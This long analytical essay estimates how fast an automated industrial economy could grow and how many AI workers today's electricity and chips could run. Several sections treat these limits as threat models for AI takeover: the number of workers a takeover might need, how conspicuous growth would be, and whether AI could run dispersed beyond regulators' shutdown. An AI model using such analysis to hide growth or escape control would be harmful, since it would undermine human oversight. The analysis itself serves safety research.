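In today's economy, workers are the main limit on growth. Building twice as many factories is pointless if nobody is available to staff them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If robots could staff new factories, the economy could put nearly all its output into more factories, machines and robots. The limit on growth would then be how fast equipment can make more equipment.

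A made-up economy with a single industry shows how this becomes a growth rate. Suppose it owns machines worth 100 and uses them to make machines worth 120 a year. It uses up 40 of those in production and needs another 10 to replace worn-out ones, which leaves new machines worth 70. These start making more machines as soon as they are finished, so the stock grows continuously at a rate of 0.7 per year:

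doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.7 = 0.693 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1 year.

With 400 industries, the sums have to balance for every product at once:

output of a product = amount that industries use up + amount that replaces worn-out capital + *g* × amount in the capital stock.

Here *g* is the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest *g* that all industries can sustain together. Growing at that rate requires a particular mix of industries. Steel mills need machine tools, which are themselves made of steel, so an economy with too many of either would leave some idle. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with about 1% in the United States today.

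The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds a growth rate of 0.61 per year, or a doubling time of 1.1 years, if labour is free and factories work their present hours. The doubling time is close to a year because industrial equipment makes goods worth a large part of its own value every year, as Davidson and Hadshar's figures for US manufacturing also show. Binder then makes the modelled economy more realistic one step at a time. The table gives the doubling times for factories that run around the clock with normal maintenance stoppages and for factories that never stop.

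| What the calculation includes | With normal stoppages | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computing | 11 months | 7 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Time to build and install equipment | 14 months | 9 months |
| Part of the output going to consumption | 26 months | 15 months |

The cost of robots and chips makes little difference to how fast industry could grow, because it is small compared with the value of the work they do. Binder assumes a robot body that costs $30,000 once factories mass-produce it. Working nearly all the time at $30 an hour, it would do about $260,000 of work a year and repay its cost in six weeks. Binder says that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing wouldn't significantly affect growth. That understates the effect, since the increase lengthens the doubling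 time in his own results from 11 months to about 18, though growth would still be very fast.

All of this assumes the production methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive and machines had to last. In the series' third part, the modelled economy drops offices and driver's cabs, builds cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and returns to older methods that used more workers and less machinery. A steel mill from 1947, for example, would make sense again if fifty robots cost less than the machines that replaced fifty people. These changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Binder is confident about dropping the offices but less confident about simplifying the equipment. The estimates of how far each type of equipment could be simplified come from the AI model Claude and are not based on measurements.

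### Starting from a small automated base

Annual doubling can be misleading about the first few years, because a fully automated industry would start small. The table shows how long such an industry would take to match an existing one if it grew only by reinvesting its own output.

| Starting size, as a share of the existing industry | Doublings needed | Years at 8 months each | Years at 1 year each | Years at 2.2 years each |
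|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 10 | 22 |

A machine-run industrial base that needed nothing from people would have to include mines, refineries, power plants and a chip factory. A leading chip factory alone costs tens of billions of dollars, and 0.1% of US manufacturing capital is only about $5 billion. The base could make simpler chips or use stockpiled ones for a while, but a complete base would more likely start at around 1% than at 0.1%.

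In practice, the existing economy would help. Investors would invest heavily in robots and automated factories, and existing plants would supply them with steel and machines. In Binder's model of this for the United States, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. It takes that long because power plants are expensive and because the machine tools needed to make more machine tools are scarce at first. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

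### How fast physics would allow

A machine industry can't grow faster than the energy supply that builds it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, it takes ten days to produce the energy used to make it. If new panels were made using only energy from existing ones, their number could not double in less than about a week. With today's solar equipment, the electricity sector takes about 1.6 years to produce as much energy as went into it. An economy that ran entirely on such equipment would take about 17 months to double, even with some of the savings from not having to accommodate human workers.

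The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly new generating capacity could produce as much energy as was used to build it, given decades of better engineering. That time depends on how much material each watt of capacity requires and how much energy it takes to produce each kilogram. For most materials, the chemistry requires at least a few megajoules per kilogram, and sometimes a few tens. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice this minimum, and decades of effort have hardly narrowed the gap, so most of the improvement would have to come from using less material.

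Today's solar panels are heavy mainly because they have to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designs a system to last one year, with very thin panels, iron-air batteries and a 1,000 km power line. For each watt of average output, it needs roughly 28 grams of iron, 4 grams of carbon and a gram of copper. Making it takes 0.90 MJ per watt, and one watt delivers 0.0864 MJ a day, so:

0.90 ÷ 0.0864 ≈ 10 days.

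At the chemical minimum it would take about three. Including the factories that make the equipment, and the time materials spend in production, the system could double in about 16 days. Other versions range from about ten days to a month. The design uses perovskite solar cells, which manufacturers don't yet make at scale, and a type of battery that nobody has run this way for a year. It also covers only energy. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might slow growth more than power does, because they need longer supply chains and their limits are harder to work out from basic physics. So "weeks" is a lower bound on the doubling time of one essential industry, not a forecast for the whole economy.

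Growth also has physical limits. Covering all land on Earth with Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, just over eight doublings from present energy use. Forethought estimates the limit for solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times what the economy captures now, or between 11 and 12 doublings, with far more available in space.

Waste heat sets a limit too, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) calculates that the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water if energy use grew to about 22,000 times its starting level, or 14 doublings. That would take 67 years at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use, and 14 years at one doubling a year. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) finds that growth of about 1% a year would make a planet like Earth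 uninhabitable within about 1,000 years, which also comes to 14 doublings. The paper's models give this result whether the energy comes from fuel or from a star.

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about Nachtrieb and Smith's paper, points out that waste heat would endanger people much earlier. Present energy use releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Seven doublings would raise that to about 5 watts, more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Waste heat is therefore poor protection against AI. Machines could probably tolerate a hotter planet than people can, and an industry that kept growing without regard for the climate might kill people without attacking them.

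### Objections to annual doubling

Scarce metals would barely slow growth. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two or three times as much equipment per tonne as they do now, but mining is a very small part of the economy, and aluminium can replace copper in many uses. Oil is more of a problem. Building a fourfold larger economy would use up most of the reserves, and burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Switching to nuclear power, or to solar with four hours of battery storage, gives a doubling time of about a year and a half. Four hours of storage wouldn't last a night, so a reliable solar grid would probably grow more slowly. The lightweight solar system would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, about five times present energy use. Seawater contains plenty of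 iodine, and Binder thinks engineers could design the panels without caesium.

Construction time matters more. A factory that takes two years to build adds nothing to production until it is finished, while the rest of the economy keeps doubling. In the one-industry example, a delay of *L* years between making a machine and putting it to work changes the growth rate to:

*g* = 0.7 × e^(−*gL*).

A six-month delay raises the doubling time from one year to about 15 months, and a two-year delay raises it to two years. Binder assumes an average delay of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Most factories now take one or two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. Because materials go in gradually, the average delay is about half the construction time.

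He also leaves out order backlogs. A power transformer takes about three months to make, but buyers wait years for one. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy that has already built enough transformer factories, but less reasonable for the first few years, when everyone would be trying to buy the same machine tools, turbines and transformers at once.

Binder's faster estimates also assume that permits take no time. He agrees that regulation would slow growth, but thinks no government could keep restricting it for long, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and the countries that allowed it would soon be far richer and better armed. If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much. I expect this pressure to be weaker at first. Only a few countries have advanced AI companies or chip factories, so a few governments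 could cause a long delay if they agreed to.

The calculation already partly accounts for breakdowns, since the government's tables include how fast ordinary equipment wears out. How long robots would last is uncertain, and Lee expects them to break down far too often. A $30,000 robot that lasted three months would cost $120,000 a year to replace, less than half the value of its work. If it lasted three weeks, the replacements would cost twice as much as the work was worth. So robots could be much less durable than cars and still support fast growth, as long as other robots could do the work of replacing them.

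The most important objection is that robots may never do quite all the work. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that automation speeds up growth only slowly because of "weak links". Doing more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another, so the tasks that people still do hold back total output. Binder replies that far more people would be available for the remaining tasks. If people were needed for only one task in 20, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. He also points out that the machine economy could build factories without automating doctors or babysitters.

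The reply works better for simple jobs than for skilled ones, because an unemployed accountant can't quickly become a chip engineer. Even if the reply is right, the larger economy would still depend just as much on the people who do the tasks still left to humans.

Binder suggests that a robot run by a clever AI might not need hands as good as a human's, since amputees farm and weld with a prosthesis that is just two rigid fingers on a cable. This is a fair point about hardware, but it doesn't establish when AI will control simple grippers as well as those people do.

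Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on a forum and commented that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. Binder more or less agrees, writing that economists who forecast slow growth are really forecasting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

### How long the limits would last

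Full automation would end two kinds of protection at different times. AI systems would stop needing people as soon as one complete supply chain, even a small one, could run without human labor. They would take longer to outproduce people. Binder's figures suggest that, with the existing economy's help, the first doubling of electricity would take about four years and the second about six. A separate industrial base that started at 1% of existing industry would take about seven years to match it if it doubled annually, or 15 if much of its output went to consumption. So in addition to the time needed to reach full automation, the physical limits would probably hold for between a few years and two decades afterward.

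That much growth would be hard to hide. Supplying as much power as humanity uses now would take solar panels covering about 0.3% of the world's land, roughly the area of Sweden. Construction would rise from under 5% of output to nearly 20%, and orders for machine tools would increase enormously. Satellites can already spot a single large data centre from its cooling equipment. An AI that tried to avoid attention would have to do without the outside investment and suppliers that make early growth fast. Very small machines are the main exception, because they might multiply for some time in a few ordinary buildings before anyone noticed.

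But people who noticed the growth might not see it as a threat. Binder expects the early years to look like an investment boom, with idle factories reopening, prices for physical goods rising, and possibly more people working in factories.

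## How many AI workers today's electricity and chips could run

Until machines can build their own industry, the number of AI workers depends on the electricity and chips that people supply. Karnofsky's 300 million copies came from assumptions about a system in 2036. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 now make it possible to start from real hardware instead. The basic calculation is a division:

watts per copy = power the site draws ÷ number of copies running at the same time.

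Multiplying the result by the number of copies needed to do one professional's work gives the watts per AI worker.

### Watts per copy

Power per copy depends heavily on how many copies share a chip. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. *Batching* means serving many requests together, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Each extra copy adds some arithmetic and needs memory for its own conversation, but it hardly increases the time or energy spent reading parameters.

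*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a server with two Nvidia chips and a fairly small open model. The server drew 1,406 W while running a single coding agent and used about 830 Wh per task, which takes 35 minutes at that power. It drew 1,375 W while answering chat requests from many users, up to about 20 at a time, or roughly 69 W per request. Energy per token was 63 times higher for the lone agent than for the busy server. Batching explains only part of that gap. An agent also has more and more text to keep track of as it works, and the chips sit nearly idle while it waits for tests and other programs to finish.

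Batching also makes each copy slower. In one example from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts a chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second, so the chip goes from serving about 236 users to fewer than one. If it draws about the same power at both speeds, a copy that runs ten times as fast needs roughly 300 times as much power. This matters for Amodei's scenario, in which millions of copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 260 tokens per second would need about 1.3 million chips, or 2.2 GW at 1.7 kW per chip.

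The most useful measurements for this calculation come from a benchmark that replays whole recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns, adding agents until the system can no longer maintain a set speed (Artificial Analysis, *First results from AA-AgentPerf*, 2026). With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large Chinese open model, at 30 tokens per second per agent, Nvidia reports 61,400 simultaneous agents per megawatt on its GB300 chips and 2,600 on the older H200. That comes to 16 W and 385 W per agent.

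Those figures cover only the graphics chips and their memory. Luo and colleagues found that measuring the graphics chips alone missed 41% to 45% of the energy their server used, and cooling adds more. Epoch AI allows 2.5 W at the site for each watt of chip power. At that rate, a copy needs about 41 W on the GB300 and 960 W on the H200. The real gap between the chips may be smaller, because Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself while Artificial Analysis set up the H200. DeepSeek V4 Pro is not the most capable model. A copy of a leading company's best model could need several times as much power, but those companies don't publish the figure.

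### How many copies make a worker

A copy that writes 30 tokens per second continuously produces about 2.6 million tokens a day. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* suggests two ways to compare this with a day's human work. People think at around 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so one copy would match more than ten people. But a model may get less done per token than a person does. In tests by METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour workday would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so matching one worker would take between 0.3 and 3 copies running around the clock. The METR comparison is the better guide because it is based on finished work.

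Failed attempts increase the computing needed for each completed task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If every attempt had an independent 46% chance of success, each success would take 2.2 attempts on average. But failures aren't independent, because copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes. Success rates also vary by type of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. Running more copies may not help much with a task that none of them can do.

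Another copy, or a person, also has to work out which attempts succeeded. Counting the copies that plan, check and divide up the work, ten copies per worker seems possible. They would draw about 410 W per worker on the GB300 and nearly 10 kW on the H200.

### Other ways to estimate it

Epoch AI's article also estimates how many digital workers OpenAI could have run in 2025. It puts the company's capacity for running models at the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at 700 W. It estimates from the hardware and ChatGPT's traffic that GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing by the tokens in a human workday gives a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. At 2.5 W of site power for each watt of chip, the hardware would draw about 840 MW, which is 120 W per worker at the median and 3 W to 2 kW across the 90% range.

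The same article also estimates the number of workers from the computing power of a human brain, which it puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The hardware could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. If each worker needed as much computing power as a brain, the hardware could run only about 100,000 workers, some 70 times fewer than the estimate from counting tokens. Counting tokens is more direct because it starts from what the models use to finish a task.

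Milkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that an H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. An eight-hour day of expert work would then use 7 kWh, or 290 W averaged over 24 hours.

People who use coding agents have also estimated their own electricity use. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated the energy per token from published figures for chatbot queries and multiplied it by the number of tokens in a log of real sessions. Hunner (2026) reports the result as about 1.3 kWh a day. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather did a similar calculation and got 3.0 kWh, with a range of 1.2 to 5.9 kWh, according to Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. No company discloses how much energy a model uses to reread text it has already processed, and this accounts for much of the uncertainty.

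*TokWatt* (Bahi 2026), a database of 134 published energy estimates, uses the midpoint of the two logs, 2,150 Wh per developer per day, or an average of 90 W. Its estimate for a single task delegated to an agent is 150 Wh (range 60 to 290 Wh), three times the 50 Wh from Our World in Data. These are the least certain figures in the database, and they describe people working with agents, so they don't show how much of the work the agents did.

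AI laboratories' spending on their own researchers' AI use provides a check based on people who use agents very heavily. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Willison (2026) notes that Couch's daily use cost about $15 to $20, which works out to roughly 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, the median researcher used 180 kWh a day, an average of 7.5 kW, and the researcher at the 90th percentile averaged 72 kW.

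Each researcher had several agents, though. The Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI counted 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous AI work. More than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. Dividing 180 kWh by 5.7 gives about 32 kWh per agent-workday, so an AI worker that did one agent-workday a day would average 1.3 kW. The conversion from dollars to electricity is very rough because it uses one person's bill from January, and prices also cover chips, staff and profit. If newer chips use less electricity for each dollar of tokens, 1.3 kW is too high. But an agent may achieve less in eight hours than a person does in a working day.

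| Basis | Power per AI worker, averaged over 24 hours |
|---|---|
| GB300 benchmark, 0.3 to 3 copies per worker | 13–130 W |
| H200 benchmark, 0.3 to 3 copies per worker | 300 W–3 kW |
| Epoch AI's count of digital workers | 120 W (3 W–2 kW) |
| Milkweed's chip time per hour of work | 290 W |
| Two people's coding-agent logs | 90 W (50–250 W) |
| Spending by OpenAI's researchers | 1.3 kW |

Most of these estimates are below 1 kW, but they mainly cover software work, and several leave out failed attempts and checking. 1 kW is therefore a reasonable cautious figure for work that current models can do. The figure doesn't apply to work they can't do, where the number of AI workers is zero however much power is available.

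### From one gigawatt to the whole industry

The table uses 25 GW for AI's current power use, which lies between two estimates. Bahi cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that data centres will use 565 TWh in 2026, 31% of it in servers built for AI. Those servers would draw an average of 20 GW. The IEA's figure for 2025 is 18 GW, which would reach 27 GW if it grew by another 50%, as it did the year before.

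| Power per worker | Workers on 1 GW | Workers on 25 GW | As a share of human knowledge workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 W | 10 million | 250 million | 25% |
| 1 kW | 1 million | 25 million | 2.5% |
| 10 kW | 100,000 | 2.5 million | 0.25% |

The last column uses Milkweed's figure of roughly a billion knowledge workers worldwide. The 25 GW column assumes all of the industry's power goes to running AI workers, which is far from true today. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing power to run models in 2025 and the rest for training and experiments. No single company has all the hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power.

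Electricity limits how widely people can use AI. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave agents ten tasks a day and also did some ordinary chatting, the agents would draw about 63 GW, nearly as much as all the world's data centres in 2026. Epoch AI likewise thinks 7 million digital workers are far too few to cause explosive economic growth.

However, a takeover wouldn't require AI to do most of the world's work. The leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the world's largest employer has 2.1 million. Even at 10 kW per worker, a one-gigawatt campus could run 100,000 AI workers, about ten times the staff of those AI companies. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong essay, says that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent AI progress, so a similar number of human-level AI workers should speed it up substantially.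 The essay also gives reasons why that might not lead straight to superintelligence, such as AI abilities levelling off near the human level.

### How quickly the power per worker is falling

The power needed to run each AI worker falls as chips and their software produce more tokens per watt and as newer models need less computing to reach a given level of ability.

On a benchmark that replays real coding sessions, Nvidia reports that the GB300 produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with a larger model. It also reports that Vera Rubin, its newest system, produces up to 30 times as much per megawatt as the GB300. But Nvidia measured the Vera Rubin result itself, at a single speed of 160 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis has yet to review it. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026)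 puts the gain over the GB200 at 5.4 times, using an older model and early engineering samples. Comparisons at high speeds tend to favour new hardware, because older systems can serve very few users at those speeds. A group of AI systems that wanted as many workers as possible would run them more slowly, and the gain may be smaller at lower speeds.

OpenAI has designed its own chip for running models. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* reports that the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems in the same test. OpenAI says that one of its models helped improve the software that serves its products, which cut serving costs by 20%. Software improvements like this can increase the number of AI workers that installed chips can run.

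Progress in models is harder to measure, so researchers often use prices. Between April 2023 and March 2025, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. That is more than threefold a year, although lower profit margins could account for part of it. *AgentStop* (2026), which studies agents on personal computers, cites a two- to threefold annual gain in "intelligence per watt" for models that run locally. Bahi notes that Google reported a much larger gain for its median text prompt, which used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier.

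Ostrovsky says data centres' power requirements have been roughly doubling each year. If the power available to AI also doubled each year, and the power needed per worker fell threefold, the number of workers would grow sixfold a year, from 25 million to a billion in about two years. This assumes that the workers' ability stays fixed. Ostrovsky points out that companies have more than used up their efficiency gains by building much larger models, and the best models also spend more tokens on each problem. When Luo and colleagues turned on extended reasoning for mathematics problems, the model wrote 21% to 75% more tokens at almost the same energy per token.

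The first systems to outperform the best human experts might need far more power than today's agents. If each needed 100 kW, 25 GW would run 250,000 of them. That is far fewer than in Karnofsky's scenario, but still 25 times the number of people at the leading AI companies. If energy efficiency tripled each year, the power per worker would fall from 100 kW to 1 kW in a little over four years.

### The Landauer limit and the efficiency of the brain

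Physics sets a limit on how far efficiency can improve with ordinary computing. When a computer erases a bit, it loses information about its earlier state, and it has to release at least a minimum amount of heat. The Landauer limit gives that minimum:

energy per erased bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2.

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 K, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ J. At Forethought's figure of 10¹³ operations per joule, a current chip uses 10⁻¹³ J per operation, more than 30 million times the limit. The true gap is smaller because one operation usually erases many bits. A colder computer has a lower limit, though cooling it takes energy. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle go below the limit, but nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

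How close the brain comes to the Landauer limit depends on what counts as its computation. Sandberg divides the brain's 20 W by the limit to find the most bits it could erase each second, but uses a value for the limit that is less than half the correct one. The correct value gives about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, or around 8 million for each synapse (a connection between neurons). Simulating one synapse with the detailed model of electrical currents takes 1.2 million operations per second. If a synapse did that much computing, and each operation erased several bits, the brain would be working almost at the limit.

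But Sandberg also cites research that found networks of simple model neurons lose about one bit of information each time a neuron fires. For the whole brain, that is around 10¹¹ bits per second. Erasing that many bits would take only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ W at the Landauer limit, and the brain uses nearly 70 billion times as much. The two calculations differ so much because nobody knows how much of what happens in a synapse contributes to thinking.

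Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and hardware on LessWrong, argues that the brain is already close to the best efficiency possible for a conventional computer of its kind. He emphasises the energy needed to move signals as well as to process them. The brain stores and processes information in the same place, while a graphics processor keeps fetching numbers from separate memory. In his account, a graphics processor can do about as much raw arithmetic as a brain and uses 30 times the power, but has roughly a thousandth of the memory and memory bandwidth. Running one network the size of a brain therefore takes about a thousand processors, which can run about a thousand copies at once through batching. Adding more processors would allow more copies at about human speed, but wouldn't make each one think a thousand times faster. He expects the most efficient future AI to run on hardware that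 resembles the brain.

One reader took this to mean that an AI population would stop growing at about a billion human-brain equivalents until it could increase the world's energy supply. If the population used all the world's electricity, each equivalent would get about 3.3 kW. The reader found this reassuring, having expected a superintelligence to far exceed the combined thinking of all humanity before it reached any limit.

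Another reader replied that people would have lost control long before AI had the computing power of a billion brains, and that energy is a poor measure of ability. The reader noted that SpaceX's staff use about as much energy as the same number of randomly chosen teenagers, but only the staff can build a rocket. Cannell attributed that difference to knowledge and training, and agreed that fewer, larger minds with more experience than any person could have a strong advantage. He also accepted that the first human-level AI would probably run on large clusters of ordinary chips and use much more energy than a brain.

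The dispute matters more for the workers' speed than for their number. Even if machines never became more efficient than the brain, a worker that drew 20 W would use a fiftieth of the 1 kW assumed here, and 25 GW would run more than a billion such workers. If Cannell is wrong, the eventual number could be far higher. His argument suggests that the first systems would be numerous before they were very fast. The cost of running fast copies on today's chips suggests the same.

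### Whether supply will keep the numbers small

In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres would double their electricity use to about 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities would account for about three-quarters of the increase. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, so their use would rise to around 540 TWh, an average of 62 GW. At 1 kW per worker, that could run 62 million AI workers with no improvement in efficiency.

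Other forecasts are higher. Bahi reports that Gartner expects data centres to use more than 1,200 TWh in 2030. Ostrovsky says that AI data centres in the United States alone could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if present trends continue, not far below the 120 GW that all of American industry averaged in 2025. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay by an author with a background in energy engineering, points out that most forecasts start from supply, such as planned data centres and chip deliveries. That approach could miss how much electricity people would want if agents became useful enough to run in very large numbers. Higher demand would give companies more reason to pay for electricity, though it wouldn't produce the electricity by itself.

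The IEA expects growth to slow because of delays in grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory). Developers can get around some of these limits. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre into operation in 122 days by installing gas turbines, and notes that energy costs little compared with the chips it powers, so operators who can afford the chips can usually afford the power. If data centres cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, by reducing demand when the grid is busiest, the American grid could supply another 76 GW, although operators would already be doing this if it were easy. Shortages of memory and packaging are harder to get around, because extra power can't make up for missing chips.

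All of these shortages slow growth. To keep AI from being a threat, though, they would have to keep the number of workers below whatever a takeover needs. Nobody knows that number, but it is easy to work out how inefficient AI would have to be for a shortage of power to prevent it:

highest power per worker = power available ÷ workers needed.

If a takeover needed a million workers and AI systems could use all 25 GW, each worker could use up to 25 kW. With only 1% of that power, or 250 MW, each could use up to 250 W, which is within the range of published estimates but below the cautious figure of 1 kW. If the takeover needed only 10,000 workers, the same 250 MW would provide 25 kW for each. None of these cases would be possible if a single mind needed around 10¹⁵ W, as Stiefel and Coggan estimate, but the measured figures for current agents are at least a hundred billion times lower.

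A power shortage therefore offers real protection only if a takeover needs a very large number of workers, each worker needs far more power than today's agents do, or the AI systems can use only a small part of the world's hardware. If construction stopped, the existing 25 GW could still run 25 million workers at 1 kW each, and better software would raise that number without new chips or power plants.

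## Whether AI systems must run in a few large data centres

The location of the world's hardware partly determines how much of it a group of AI systems could use, and keep using once people tried to stop them. A gigawatt campus is easy to find. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's publications, includes an estimate even for Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which it puts at 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. A gigawatt campus also has a known owner and power supply, so a government can regulate, inspect and disconnect it. Ten thousand computers in homes and offices would be harder to control this way, because each has a different owner and draws less power than an electric heater.

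According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), many proposals for regulating AI depend on the best models being trained in a few large sites. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that the sites able to run a system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to produce it.

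### Why training favours large sites

In ordinary training, many chips each process part of a batch of text and compute how the model's parameters should change. They must then exchange and combine their results before starting the next batch. For DeepSeek V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, each exchange would take about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. Training takes about 235,000 exchanges, so Epoch AI calculates that the run would last 5,000 years.

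Large sites with their own fibre-optic links don't have this problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyses a hypothetical 10 GW training run split across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Each link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would add at most five days to a 100-day run. But each site would draw between 300 and 800 MW, so splitting the run this way would help companies find enough power without making the sites harder to see. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses for as long as they can get the power, because more sites mean more permits and more things that can fail.

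Training over the ordinary internet is possible if the participants communicate less. They can process many batches on their own before sharing results, and they can compress what they share. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used both methods. Its participants compressed each update 146-fold and spent 70 seconds communicating for every 20 minutes of computing. The model has 72 billion parameters and scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so nobody could join with a home computer.

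Home computers can help train a model if each holds only a slice of it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters this way in 40 days, using 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards. The network processed 63% as much text as a data centre with the same nominal computing power would have. The run kept going even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, about 15 times a day. In smaller experiments, training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging their results.

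In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a test of training a model with 100 billion parameters, split among 48 single chips in five American data centres. It ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place, but the developers stopped it after two days to save money. At 9,000 tokens per second, it would have taken about four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did. 0G Labs (2026) claims in a press release that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025. It has begun retraining that model in public.

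The table compares the three runs with Grok 4. The figure for Grok 4 is Epoch AI's rough estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and the figures for the other runs use the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens of text | Computation, compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 1/20,000 |
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 1/1,000 |
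| Cruz | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 1/760,000 |

Training over the internet is growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the leading companies. But Epoch AI doubts that it will catch up this decade, mainly because organisers are unlikely to gather enough hardware. Adding participants also brings diminishing returns. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single site to get the same result.

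These networks also depended on central services. Participants in Lidin and colleagues' run exchanged updates through storage provided by the company Cloudflare, and a single gatekeeper program admitted machines to Avraham and colleagues' run. Somebody could have stopped either run without visiting any of the participants. A dispersed AI system would have to manage without such services or keep replacing them.

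Improving an existing model over the internet is easier than training a new one. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones. Most of the computing goes into the attempts, which machines can make separately. Prime Intellect, a company that specialises in dispersed training, used more than 800 machines to improve a model with 32 billion parameters this way. So a dispersed group of AI systems probably couldn't train a leading model from scratch, but it might be able to somewhat improve the models it already had.

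### How far home hardware lags

Epoch AI compared the best models anywhere with those that fit on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. In data up to August 2025, models that fit on the card matched the best scores of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability in July 2025, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1, released the previous December. But developers may tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

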